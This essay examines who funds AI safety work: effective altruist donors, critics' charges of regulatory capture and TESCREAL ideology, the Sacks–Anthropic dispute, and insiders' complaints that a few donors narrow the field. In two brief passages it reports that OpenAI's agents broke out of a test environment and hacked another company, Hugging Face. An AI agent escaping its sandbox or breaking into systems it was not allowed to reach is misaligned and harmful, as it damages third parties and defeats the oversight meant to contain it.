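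This is good evidence that the community exists, but it doesn't show how much of the field the community covers. A team that starts from an effective altruist's grant list will mostly find people with ties to effective altruism. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought the community varied in nationality, profession and financial interest, but gave examples rather than counts. He was also a fellow of Tarbell, the nonprofit accused of paying for frightening coverage of AI. But insiders and sympathetic writers describe the field as isolated too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who feared existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes Ahmed's findings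 as a warning that everyone in the field could end up thinking alike, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check them.

On Overthink, Ahmed said that the community does not really challenge capitalism or the marketing that gets people to adopt AI, and she suggested that effective altruism preserves the status quo while its members feel radical. These interpretations go well beyond what forums and prize competitions could show. To support them, she would need cases in which a company sold more, or escaped a rule, because of the community's work.

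Sociologists have also studied how the largest safety funder decided whom to trust. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety, drawing on documents and about 60 interviews for the AI case. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly because few people with relevant knowledge endorsed its mission. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had changed its mind after what it called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already warned of the danger. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than the philosopher Nick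 Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $14 million. The funder had taken advice from people who were already worried, then paid to turn their concerns into a field of research. Critics can fairly call this circular, although any donor who enters a subject that universities have ignored will face a similar difficulty. Some of the interviews are evidence against this criticism. One computer science professor told the researchers that he avoided safety work because he would lose his funding, which suggests that funders of his department favoured other topics. An Open Philanthropy researcher admitted to "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had turned towards existential risk, and other effective altruists.

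### From utopia to profit

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the AI companies and their race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to remake human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians believe that superhuman intelligence will soon transform the world.

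*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres that draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres find that the TESCREAL ideologies share members and ancestors, promise either paradise or doom, carry discriminatory attitudes such as a preoccupation with IQ, and have very rich supporters. They infer that the AGI project continues the eugenics tradition, and that "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility because a company can present itself as humanity's protector while it sells unsafe products and gathers power.

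Torres told Hendrix that profit explains only part of what the AI companies do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested to make money, but two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were long involved in the movement before they started the company. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first funding, and Sam Altman has credited him with drawing Altman and others into AGI. If Torres is right, people who now warn of doom helped start the race to build AGI. That history doesn't show that today's safety groups work for the companies. Torres agrees that many AI employees reject the worldview or have never noticed it.

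Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares it to "liberal democracy", a term that would help a medieval peasant understand what Republicans and Democrats have in common, but not how either party votes. Jaiswal's summary lists both Marc Andreessen and Jaan Tallinn among the rich men who hold TESCREAL ideas or hopes. Andreessen helps to pay for the campaign against strict AI rules, while Tallinn's fund supports groups that want such rules. We therefore cannot predict which policies either man's money will support from the label alone.

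Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, independent of eugenics, that companies should build tools with defined uses. A hospital can test a program that reads chest scans because its purpose is clear, but nobody can draw up a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Someone could accept this argument while rejecting their whole history of TESCREAL.

The critics are a close community too. Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that the contributors peer-reviewed one another's papers. She and her co-editor said that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors like them from writing about power. Their work remains influential, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses both papers to argue that AI safety neglects anti-Black racism. It also objects that AI companies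 design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities affected.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes the most direct argument that safety ideas suit the industry. In its 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to treating AGI as inevitable, to false precision about its risks, and to presenting one moral theory as neutral. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. A longtermist might calculate the expected benefit as

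$$10^{12} \times 10^{-9} = 1{,}000$$

lives, enough to rank the grant above a new hospital. But the one in a billion is a guess, and so is the trillion. Müller and Spielkamp add that dignity and rights drop out of the sum because nobody can put a number on them.

They infer that such an ethics "conveniently" leaves current business models alone, because the companies keep their profits if superintelligence stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. Profits would not matter after such a catastrophe, but a compulsory test or a pause in training to prevent it would cost a company money within months. Brennan also disputes that people worry about AI because of calculations like the one above. Most of them expect dangerous AI well before 2100 and think it quite likely, so they fear for people alive now. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects mainly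 to the calculations that put them ahead of everything else.

### The commercial argument

A rule that costs every company the same amount burdens small companies most. If an AI licence costs $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million pays half. The large company might welcome the licence, because it would lose little and face fewer competitors.

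Deborah Raji made this argument in 2023 against the licensing plan of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. She said that only some companies could cope with licences and that the plan "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated her words but also attributed to her the claim that Open Philanthropy wanted licences *because* they would protect companies in its network. Her quoted words describe the effects of licensing, not the funder's motives. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on a blog critical of big finance, treated the same Politico investigation as proof that the network wanted policies to favour Silicon Valley.

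Critics also think that frightening talk sells AI. A customer who hears that a model could threaten civilisation may conclude that it can do routine work such as accounting. Ahmed said on Overthink that, for critics such as Gebru, even activists who want to stop AI add to the hype by describing the systems as powerful. She also pointed to Raji's work on the "fallacy of functionality", the mistake of assuming that an AI product does what its makers promise. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, so a warning about powerful AI no longer has to be an exaggeration.

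The advertising theory also fits badly with Sacks's complaint that the same warnings have made Americans hate AI. Both could be true if the warnings impress investors and generals but frighten the public, though no one in this dispute has measured how each group responds.

Ahmed told Hendrix that lawmakers who listen to speculative fears have less time for problems with known solutions, and Raji has the same worry. Lawmakers' time is limited, but warnings of extinction may also have persuaded some who would otherwise have ignored AI to spend time on it. Comparing the number of hearings and bills on bias or privacy before and after existential risk became a popular subject would help show which effect was larger.

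### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks directed the commercial argument at one company, Anthropic. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The dispute seems to have started with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in late September. The law requires AI developers to be more open about their work and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

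Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many things. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and supported SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. Clark wanted simple rules with thresholds that exempt start-ups, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that he thinks damaged the nuclear industry.

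The thresholds are a strong answer to the complaint about start-ups, because exempt companies pay nothing to comply. They are a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wanted an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic had already proposed its own transparency framework as a model for federal law, and a company gains from a rule that it already follows and its competitors do not. But a company that believed in transparency would also adopt it early and then ask for a law, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from SB 53.

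Raji and Sacks both say that fear of a distant catastrophe leads to rules that protect powerful companies from competition. But Raji wants regulators to deal with the harm that AI systems already do, while Sacks wants fewer rules altogether. If they are right about licences, a legislature could follow Raji by regulating how companies use AI in hiring or policing, or follow Sacks by doing very little.

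### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Several safety donors have also put money into AI companies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and that Moskovitz had taken part. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic a year later, and its bankruptcy estate has since sold the shares. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

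Such a donor has a conflict of interest whenever a group he funds takes a position on a rule that would affect his shares. The conflict does not show which position he will favour. Someone who thought AI might kill his children could well accept a loss on his investment, and he might have bought the shares to support the company he considered most careful. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) compares some philanthropy to gas companies' publicity about their work with conservationists, and warns that sincere donors, including effective altruists, can also go wrong. The New Republic describes effective altruism as a moral excuse for great wealth, though not for everyone in the movement.

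TNW puts Coefficient Giving's donations since 2014 at about $7 billion, and nearly all of that has come from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI models, so the fortune is not entirely separate from the industry, but its value is not tied to that of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Future safety money may come from wealth tied to the AI companies. Ransohoff estimated AI philanthropic assets at $370 billion, which would yield $37 billion a year if the donors paid out a tenth annually. Berger expects roughly $40 billion a year, which he notes would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small share would greatly exceed what the field receives now. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations double and donors give faster.

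The pledges of Anthropic's founders show how much these sums depend on company valuations. The $37.8 billion estimate was based on a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, the pledges would be worth about $174 billion if the founders' share of the company had stayed the same, but new share issues will have reduced that share.

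TNW concludes that if AI shares crash, the budgets for checking AI companies will shrink too, perhaps just when the companies are cutting corners to survive. When shares are rising, a policy group that hopes for grants from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to recommend a rule that would lower the share price, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to hold back. Evaluators who test the companies' models face this pressure most directly. Anthropic itself is also giving money to nonprofits, with $200 million committed alongside the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofit organisations.

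Berger answers, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation work on many of the same issues and compare notes. The OpenAI Foundation has also hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease. But Berger argues that someone has to pay for safeguards before governments are ready, and "you don't necessarily want" the companies to regulate themselves. This is a good reason for philanthropists to fund the work, but it leaves open how a grantee can stay independent if most of its donors one day hold shares in the companies it criticises.

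### Rules the companies opposed

The clearest case against the charge that safety money mainly serves the AI companies is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has received money from Tallinn's fund, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Start-ups training small models would have been exempt, though some feared that large companies would stop releasing free models for them to build on.

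Anthropic, by contrast, asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it supported SB 53. A critic could therefore argue that safety money serves Anthropic, the developer with the closest ties to effective altruism, rather than the whole industry. This narrower charge fits the history of the two bills better, but the critic would still have to explain why Anthropic would gain from rules that also bind it.

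Election spending also counts against the broader charge. If strict regulation protected OpenAI from competitors, the gifts its president, Greg Brockman, made to Leading the Future would weaken his own company. Critics could reply that large companies fight strict rules and then settle for mild ones. SB 53 may be an example, since OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

Some safety activists oppose the companies outright. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, spoke at a "Stop the AI Race" demonstration in 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Ahmed said on Overthink that people who want to halt AI are "not particularly well funded", and a critic could infer that donors prefer groups the companies can tolerate. The Future of Life Institute is a large exception. It organised the 2023 open letter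 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it had hundreds of millions of dollars from Buterin.

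## The complaint from inside that a few donors narrow the field

Some of the sharpest critics of the safety funders share the funders' fear of advanced AI and want more money spent on reducing the danger. They argue that when a field has so few large donors, work that those donors find embarrassing, risky or unfamiliar tends not to happen. Most of them do not accuse the donors of bad faith.

The argument became public in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work and would not enter new fields for the time being. The dropped work made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of it. Alexander Berger apologised to the groups affected and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk.

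Dustin Moskovitz said he was not short of money, but unusual grants also took up his attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence, and he wanted other donors to share those burdens. Good Ventures declined, for example, to fund research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. Moskovitz said he did think digital minds deserve moral concern, but he preferred that someone else pay for the work.

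The narrowing that insiders describe is a different problem from ideological capture. Suppose a former Republican Senate aide wants to found a think tank on AI risk. If a donor captured the think tank, it would open, but its reports would follow the donor's beliefs whatever the evidence. In the case insiders describe, the donor may agree with everything the aide plans to write but decline to fund it because the association would be awkward. The aide takes a job at a bank, and the think tank never opens. Nobody has changed their mind, and an outsider who reads existing groups' reports will find nothing wrong with them.

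### Good Ventures and the American right

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost its funding from Good Ventures, made the most serious accusation. On 6 November a reader reposted a comment of his in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024), which had asked affected groups to come forward. In the comment, Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want the association. He feared that groups would avoid conservatives to protect their grants, and that this would make AI policy partisan. He said he was partly speculating, but was confident of the broad trend.

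Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false", and gave no evidence. Another reader pointed to a grant for a Norwegian think tank that works with conservative lawmakers, but Habryka had meant American politics. Habryka then gave a chatbot a list of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024. The chatbot found no grants to right-of-centre American policy groups and 11 for left-of-centre policy work. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot chose the labels and because none of the 11 grants was for AI. They concerned housing, foreign aid, economic development, food and farm animals, so by the same test Open Philanthropy had funded no left-of-centre AI policy either.

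Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, gave a fuller answer on 14 November in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that most people in the field were personally left of centre, which made work with conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. A reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them. On 19 November Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and far from Habryka's description. Another reader asked which kinds he meant but got no answer.

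Muehlhauser did not think the restriction should change what anyone did. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors and, he said, had consistently helped such projects find money. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk. After years of searching, his team had found only a few proposals it considered good enough. Good Ventures itself funded groups that work with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship.

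Habryka replied that the donor's tastes might explain why proposals were scarce. Founders know who the largest donor is and roughly what it dislikes, so some will plan a different project or none. The other donors were a poor substitute because, by Muehlhauser's account, they declined most of what Open Philanthropy recommended. Habryka also suspected that Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do this work well.

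Under either explanation, Open Philanthropy would receive few good proposals from the right. Telling the two apart would require finding people who considered founding a group and gave up, and a funder would have no record of them. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, along with research on the moral standing of AI systems. This change offers a partial test, because if Habryka was right, more conservative founders should have applied afterwards. Berger did not regard the change as large, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors, but his announcement confirms that Good Ventures had been applying a narrower rule.

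The two men also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. On 14 November Habryka put Good Ventures' share at 95 per cent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. On 19 November Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, but gave no percentage. He pointed to a project that several donors were funding together. Habryka estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into it, and gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for raising that money. Set against Good Ventures' grants of about $600 million a year, this came to

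$$\frac{0.5 \times 20}{600 + 0.5 \times 20} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the total. With full credit it would have been about 3 per cent. Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 was above 90 per cent.

Habryka was talking about all of Open Philanthropy's causes, however, and accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser's post suggests that it was lower for catastrophic risks in general. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on those risks in the past year. Even if the sum was only $20 million, Good Ventures would have needed to spend $380 million on such risks to reach 95 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with a budget of $600 million and Muehlhauser's statement that far more went to global health than to AI. Habryka could answer that some of those donors would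 have given anyway, and he did not count such gifts as Open Philanthropy's influence. Still, a new AI policy group probably had more alternatives to Good Ventures than his 95 per cent figure implies.

Habryka also thought that people were penalised for criticising the donor. In his post of 14 November, Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but thought this much less true of Good Ventures. His "honest best guess" was that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz, and that criticising Open Philanthropy was much less risky. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted about thirty examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, though two of the critics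 turned out to be journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The examples show that grantees could criticise the companies, which is easier than criticising their own funder. Moskovitz came closer to conceding Habryka's point in the summer of 2024, when he told Habryka that his own decisions had had a chilling effect, judging by Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

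### Campaigns for a pause

Holly Elmore of PauseAI has argued that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns to pause AI development because they feared losing influence with the companies. The motive is plausible, since a foundation that hopes to persuade a company to adopt a safety policy has a reason not to fund protests against it. Habryka's reposted comment in Tremlett's thread offers some support. He thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded attacks on OpenAI, because the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 had already ruined relations between the two organisations. He thought criticism of Anthropic was slightly risky, particularly if the critic said that the company should stop.

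But a funder could also reject such campaigns because it expects them to fail. In December 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly". He also thought most of the concrete progress so far, such as government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working out of public view for years. Funders who believe this will spend little on street protest even if they have no friends at AI companies. Habryka guessed that the quiet work had done more harm than good, partly because the people doing it often could not state their real motives. The dispute about protest is therefore partly about strategy, and access to companies may explain less of it than Elmore thinks.

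Not every safety funder stayed away. A commenter under *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee's account of how the Center for AI Policy closed, noted that Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports PauseAI. Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, whose AI development PauseAI wants to stop.

### The Center for AI Policy

Outsiders rarely learn why a safety group failed to get a grant, but the director of the Center for AI Policy published his rejection letters. The Center, a 501(c)(4) launched in 2023, asked Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models and to let a new federal office block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory, but it did not call for a pause.

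In May 2025 the director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, and its money would run out at the end of the month. Several donors had given six-figure sums in 2024 after half-hour Zoom calls, but in 2025 the Center asked eight funders and individual donors for money without success, and it closed soon afterwards.

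The letters were short. Open Philanthropy praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. It also held 501(c)(4) groups to an unusually high standard, because "heightened sensitivities" and less favourable tax treatment made money for them scarce. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, said it knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe he was worried that the Center had given up, or would give up, a clear message about extinction to gain influence in Washington. An evaluator for Tallinn's fund, which had supported the Center before, admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

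The letters came closest to mentioning reputation with the word "sensitivities". A government relations specialist who commented under Green-Lowe's post suggested more directly that press stories such as Politico's had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors by linking advocacy groups to their funders. The commenter did not know whether this had affected any decision about the Center. If it had, the outside critics who complain that a few donors run everything would have helped make those donors more selective.

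Green-Lowe himself blamed the backgrounds of the people who choose the grants. Using public profiles from five funders, he counted one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He gave the borderline cases half weight and the last group 15 per cent, which made

$$1 + 5 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0.15 = 5$$

advocates. By a similar method he arrived at 19 academic researchers, nearly four for each advocate. He also estimated that American AI governance groups employed three researchers for every advocate, and concluded that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. The weights are his own, and two similar ratios do not show that one caused the other. His further complaint, that none of the funders scored AI governance applications against detailed written criteria, is easier to check, and the letters he published contain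 no scores.

*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the former employee's account, is harder on the Center. It describes an organisation that hired too fast, lacked technical expertise, disagreed about its direction and lost two founding members early. People who knew the funders told the author that these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy, and the author came to give the problems more weight. The funders also had reason to be stricter with advocates than with researchers, because clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or leave a bad law in place for decades, while a weak research paper wastes money.

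Even so, the author thinks the funders set the bar too high. The author's best guess is that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy, or 2.5 per cent of the perhaps $800 million spent on AI safety, though the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. Part of the reason the share is so small is that many foundations cannot give to a 501(c)(4). Some large donors did pay for advocacy by others. Good Ventures made a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Tallinn's fund supported several lobbying groups.

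The Center's closure is therefore poor evidence that safety donors reject advocacy. It better shows how quickly a group can fail when its potential funders listen to one another. Green-Lowe wrote that some of them had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding, and he could not find out who had said so or why.

### More donors, few groups

The mix of funders has changed since Habryka and Muehlhauser argued about it. In 2025 donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed, so Good Ventures' share was roughly 80 per cent. Habryka might count some of that $200 million differently, but the gap from 95 per cent is large. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action matched the former employee's estimate of the entire field's annual spending on direct advocacy. The company's founders have pledged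 far larger sums to charity, some of which may go to AI safety. Good Ventures' AI grants are growing too, so it may remain the largest donor in AI safety for some time.

The number of grantmakers has not kept pace with the money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be between $17 million and $33 million each.

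In *The Flood* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the new donors will also find very few places to send political money. Only a handful of safety groups in Washington have experienced lobbyists, a reputable super PAC and contacts across Congress, and most of those groups use the same tactics. New donors could give these groups more than the groups can use well and provoke a backlash, or they could keep their money. Existing groups would gain most, because a record of large campaigns attracts the next donor.

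His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and increased funding for the government's centre for AI standards. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override and, according to Leicht, left out what the bill would have done for safety.

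Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. He also thinks the groups had sensible reasons to refuse. They expected a better offer later, and their wide alliance against overriding state laws included trade unions and child safety campaigners who would never accept such a bargain. He doubts that the bill would have passed in any case. He worries that what happened to Trahan will deter the next legislator who cares about AI safety but wants to try a different compromise. He names no one who stayed silent for this reason, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

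Habryka worried about dependence on one donor, which new donors should reduce. They will not solve Leicht's problem unless some of them pay to start new groups, which takes longer than funding established ones. The funders' high bar for advocacy in 2025 may have made starting new groups harder. The Center for AI Policy had its own model law and contacts in Congress, and its former employee was still hoping that someone would found a successor.

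## The defence that funding does not refute an argument

Someone can believe that a few donors have too much power over AI safety and still think this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Most of the published replies to the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism make a version of this point. The best-known defenders are Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Several journalists have joined them, including one who finds the movement absurd. They argue that a claim does not become false because of who paid for it, that people feared AI long before donors took up the subject, and that many people who never received a grant now share the fear.

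### Where a claim comes from

Judging a claim true or false by its origin is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. A company that sells fire sprinklers has an obvious motive for telling a hotel that its wiring is dangerous, but that motive does not affect whether the wiring is dangerous. Matthew Adelstein made a similar point about AI when he told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

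In his syndicated column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer complains that the memo circulating in the White House revived his most controversial opinions on subjects outside effective altruism. Its writer did not show that these opinions had influenced the movement. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes a related mistake he calls "the Weirdo Argument", the habit of dismissing people's warnings because they are odd or live in unconventional ways. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved.

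Critics of the movement can accept this defence too. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism largely nonsense and expresses unease that so many people who fear AI believe them, but it warns readers not to conclude that "AI is fine". Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from The Economist, complains that critics find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". It then makes two objections to the movement's reasoning that do not depend on who funds whom. It argues that nobody can reliably calculate the interests of trillions of future people, and that a small group that is sure of its sums may come to think that only its members can be trusted with AI.

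Singer and Robinson also say that critics mistake one part of effective altruism for the whole. In Mint's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, Singer calls the idea that the movement is all about AI safety a "complete mischaracterization". His column cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have put the movement's resources into reducing present suffering and 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

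Robinson accepts that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but told AFP that global health has received much more money for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The gap may be closing, since AI grants in 2026 are estimated to be about level with those for global health.

These replies correct a stereotype but do little to settle the argument about AI. Weiss-Blatt objects to the donors who fund AI safety, not to people who buy bed nets. The 340,000 lives that GiveWell expects its donors' gifts to save are no more evidence about whether AI is dangerous than Singer's opinions on other subjects are.

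### Fears that came before the grants

Singer points out that Alan Turing warned about superintelligent machines in the 1950s. In *the ai people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a self-described sceptic of AI safety lists films that had made the idea familiar: *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Eliezer Yudkowsky began his warnings in the 2000s. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI.

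The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, came later. Holden Karnofsky at first declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016. *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Techdirt's hostile account of the movement's turn from global poverty to AI, gives that date, so the two sides agree on the order of events.

The donors therefore did not invent the fear. But an idea can exist for decades without affecting any law, and money may explain why this one moved from films to congressional hearings. Some of the movement's admirers think the people it supported made the difference. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher initially put off by the movement's interest in AI, told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He meant it as praise, but Weiss-Blatt could quote it as evidence of the funding's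 influence. The forum sceptic thinks the films had more influence. A defender cannot easily argue both that the public would have worried anyway and that the movement deserves the credit.

### Agreement from people without grants

Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no state or company could manage the risks of AI alone, and that both supported international safeguards. Singer also cites Demis Hassabis and Musk, who broadly agreed with Amodei's call for slower development, and Bill Gates, who has said that AI could cause a billion deaths. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the engineer Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

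Some of these people are less independent of the donors than the argument requires. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, raises a similar doubt about the roughly 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed a letter on 28 July 2026 asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. It reports that two nonprofits helped to organise the letter. One, Encode AI, receives money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future of Life Institute. The leaders of the other, Guidelight AI Standards, had worked for or donated to groups in or near the effective altruism movement.

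The newspaper concludes that effective altruists planned the campaign in advance. The nonprofits' help could explain how so many signatures appeared on one letter a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It doesn't explain why the employees agreed with the letter, especially since many of them could lose money if their companies slowed down.

Mowshowitz also cites the resignations as evidence against a different theory, that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products or shape the rules. He argues that companies with such a plan would not discourage staff from discussing the risks, and that the most worried employees would not keep resigning so they could speak. But a company could let its chief executive talk about danger while keeping everyone else quiet, so the argument is stronger against the theory of an industry-wide campaign than against suspicion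 of one chief executive.

### How much a funded report should change a reader's mind

A funder cannot make a claim false, but it can make a report weaker evidence if the group would have published the same report whatever it found. For example, a hotel manager who gets a fire warning from a sprinkler company should still consider it, but should ask whether the company tells every hotel the same thing.

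Suppose a reader gives some danger a 30 per cent chance of being real. A group then publishes a report that says it is real. If the danger exists, the group had a 0.8 probability of saying so, and if it does not, a 0.2 probability of saying so by mistake. Out of 100 such dangers, 30 would be real and the group would warn about 24 of them. It would also warn about 14 of the 70 that were not real. The reader should now believe in the danger with probability

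$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

Now suppose the group depends on a donor who already believes in the danger, and would issue a warning with probability 0.5 even when nothing is wrong. The group now gives 35 false alarms, and the same report moves the reader only to

$$\frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.24}{0.59} \approx 41\%$$

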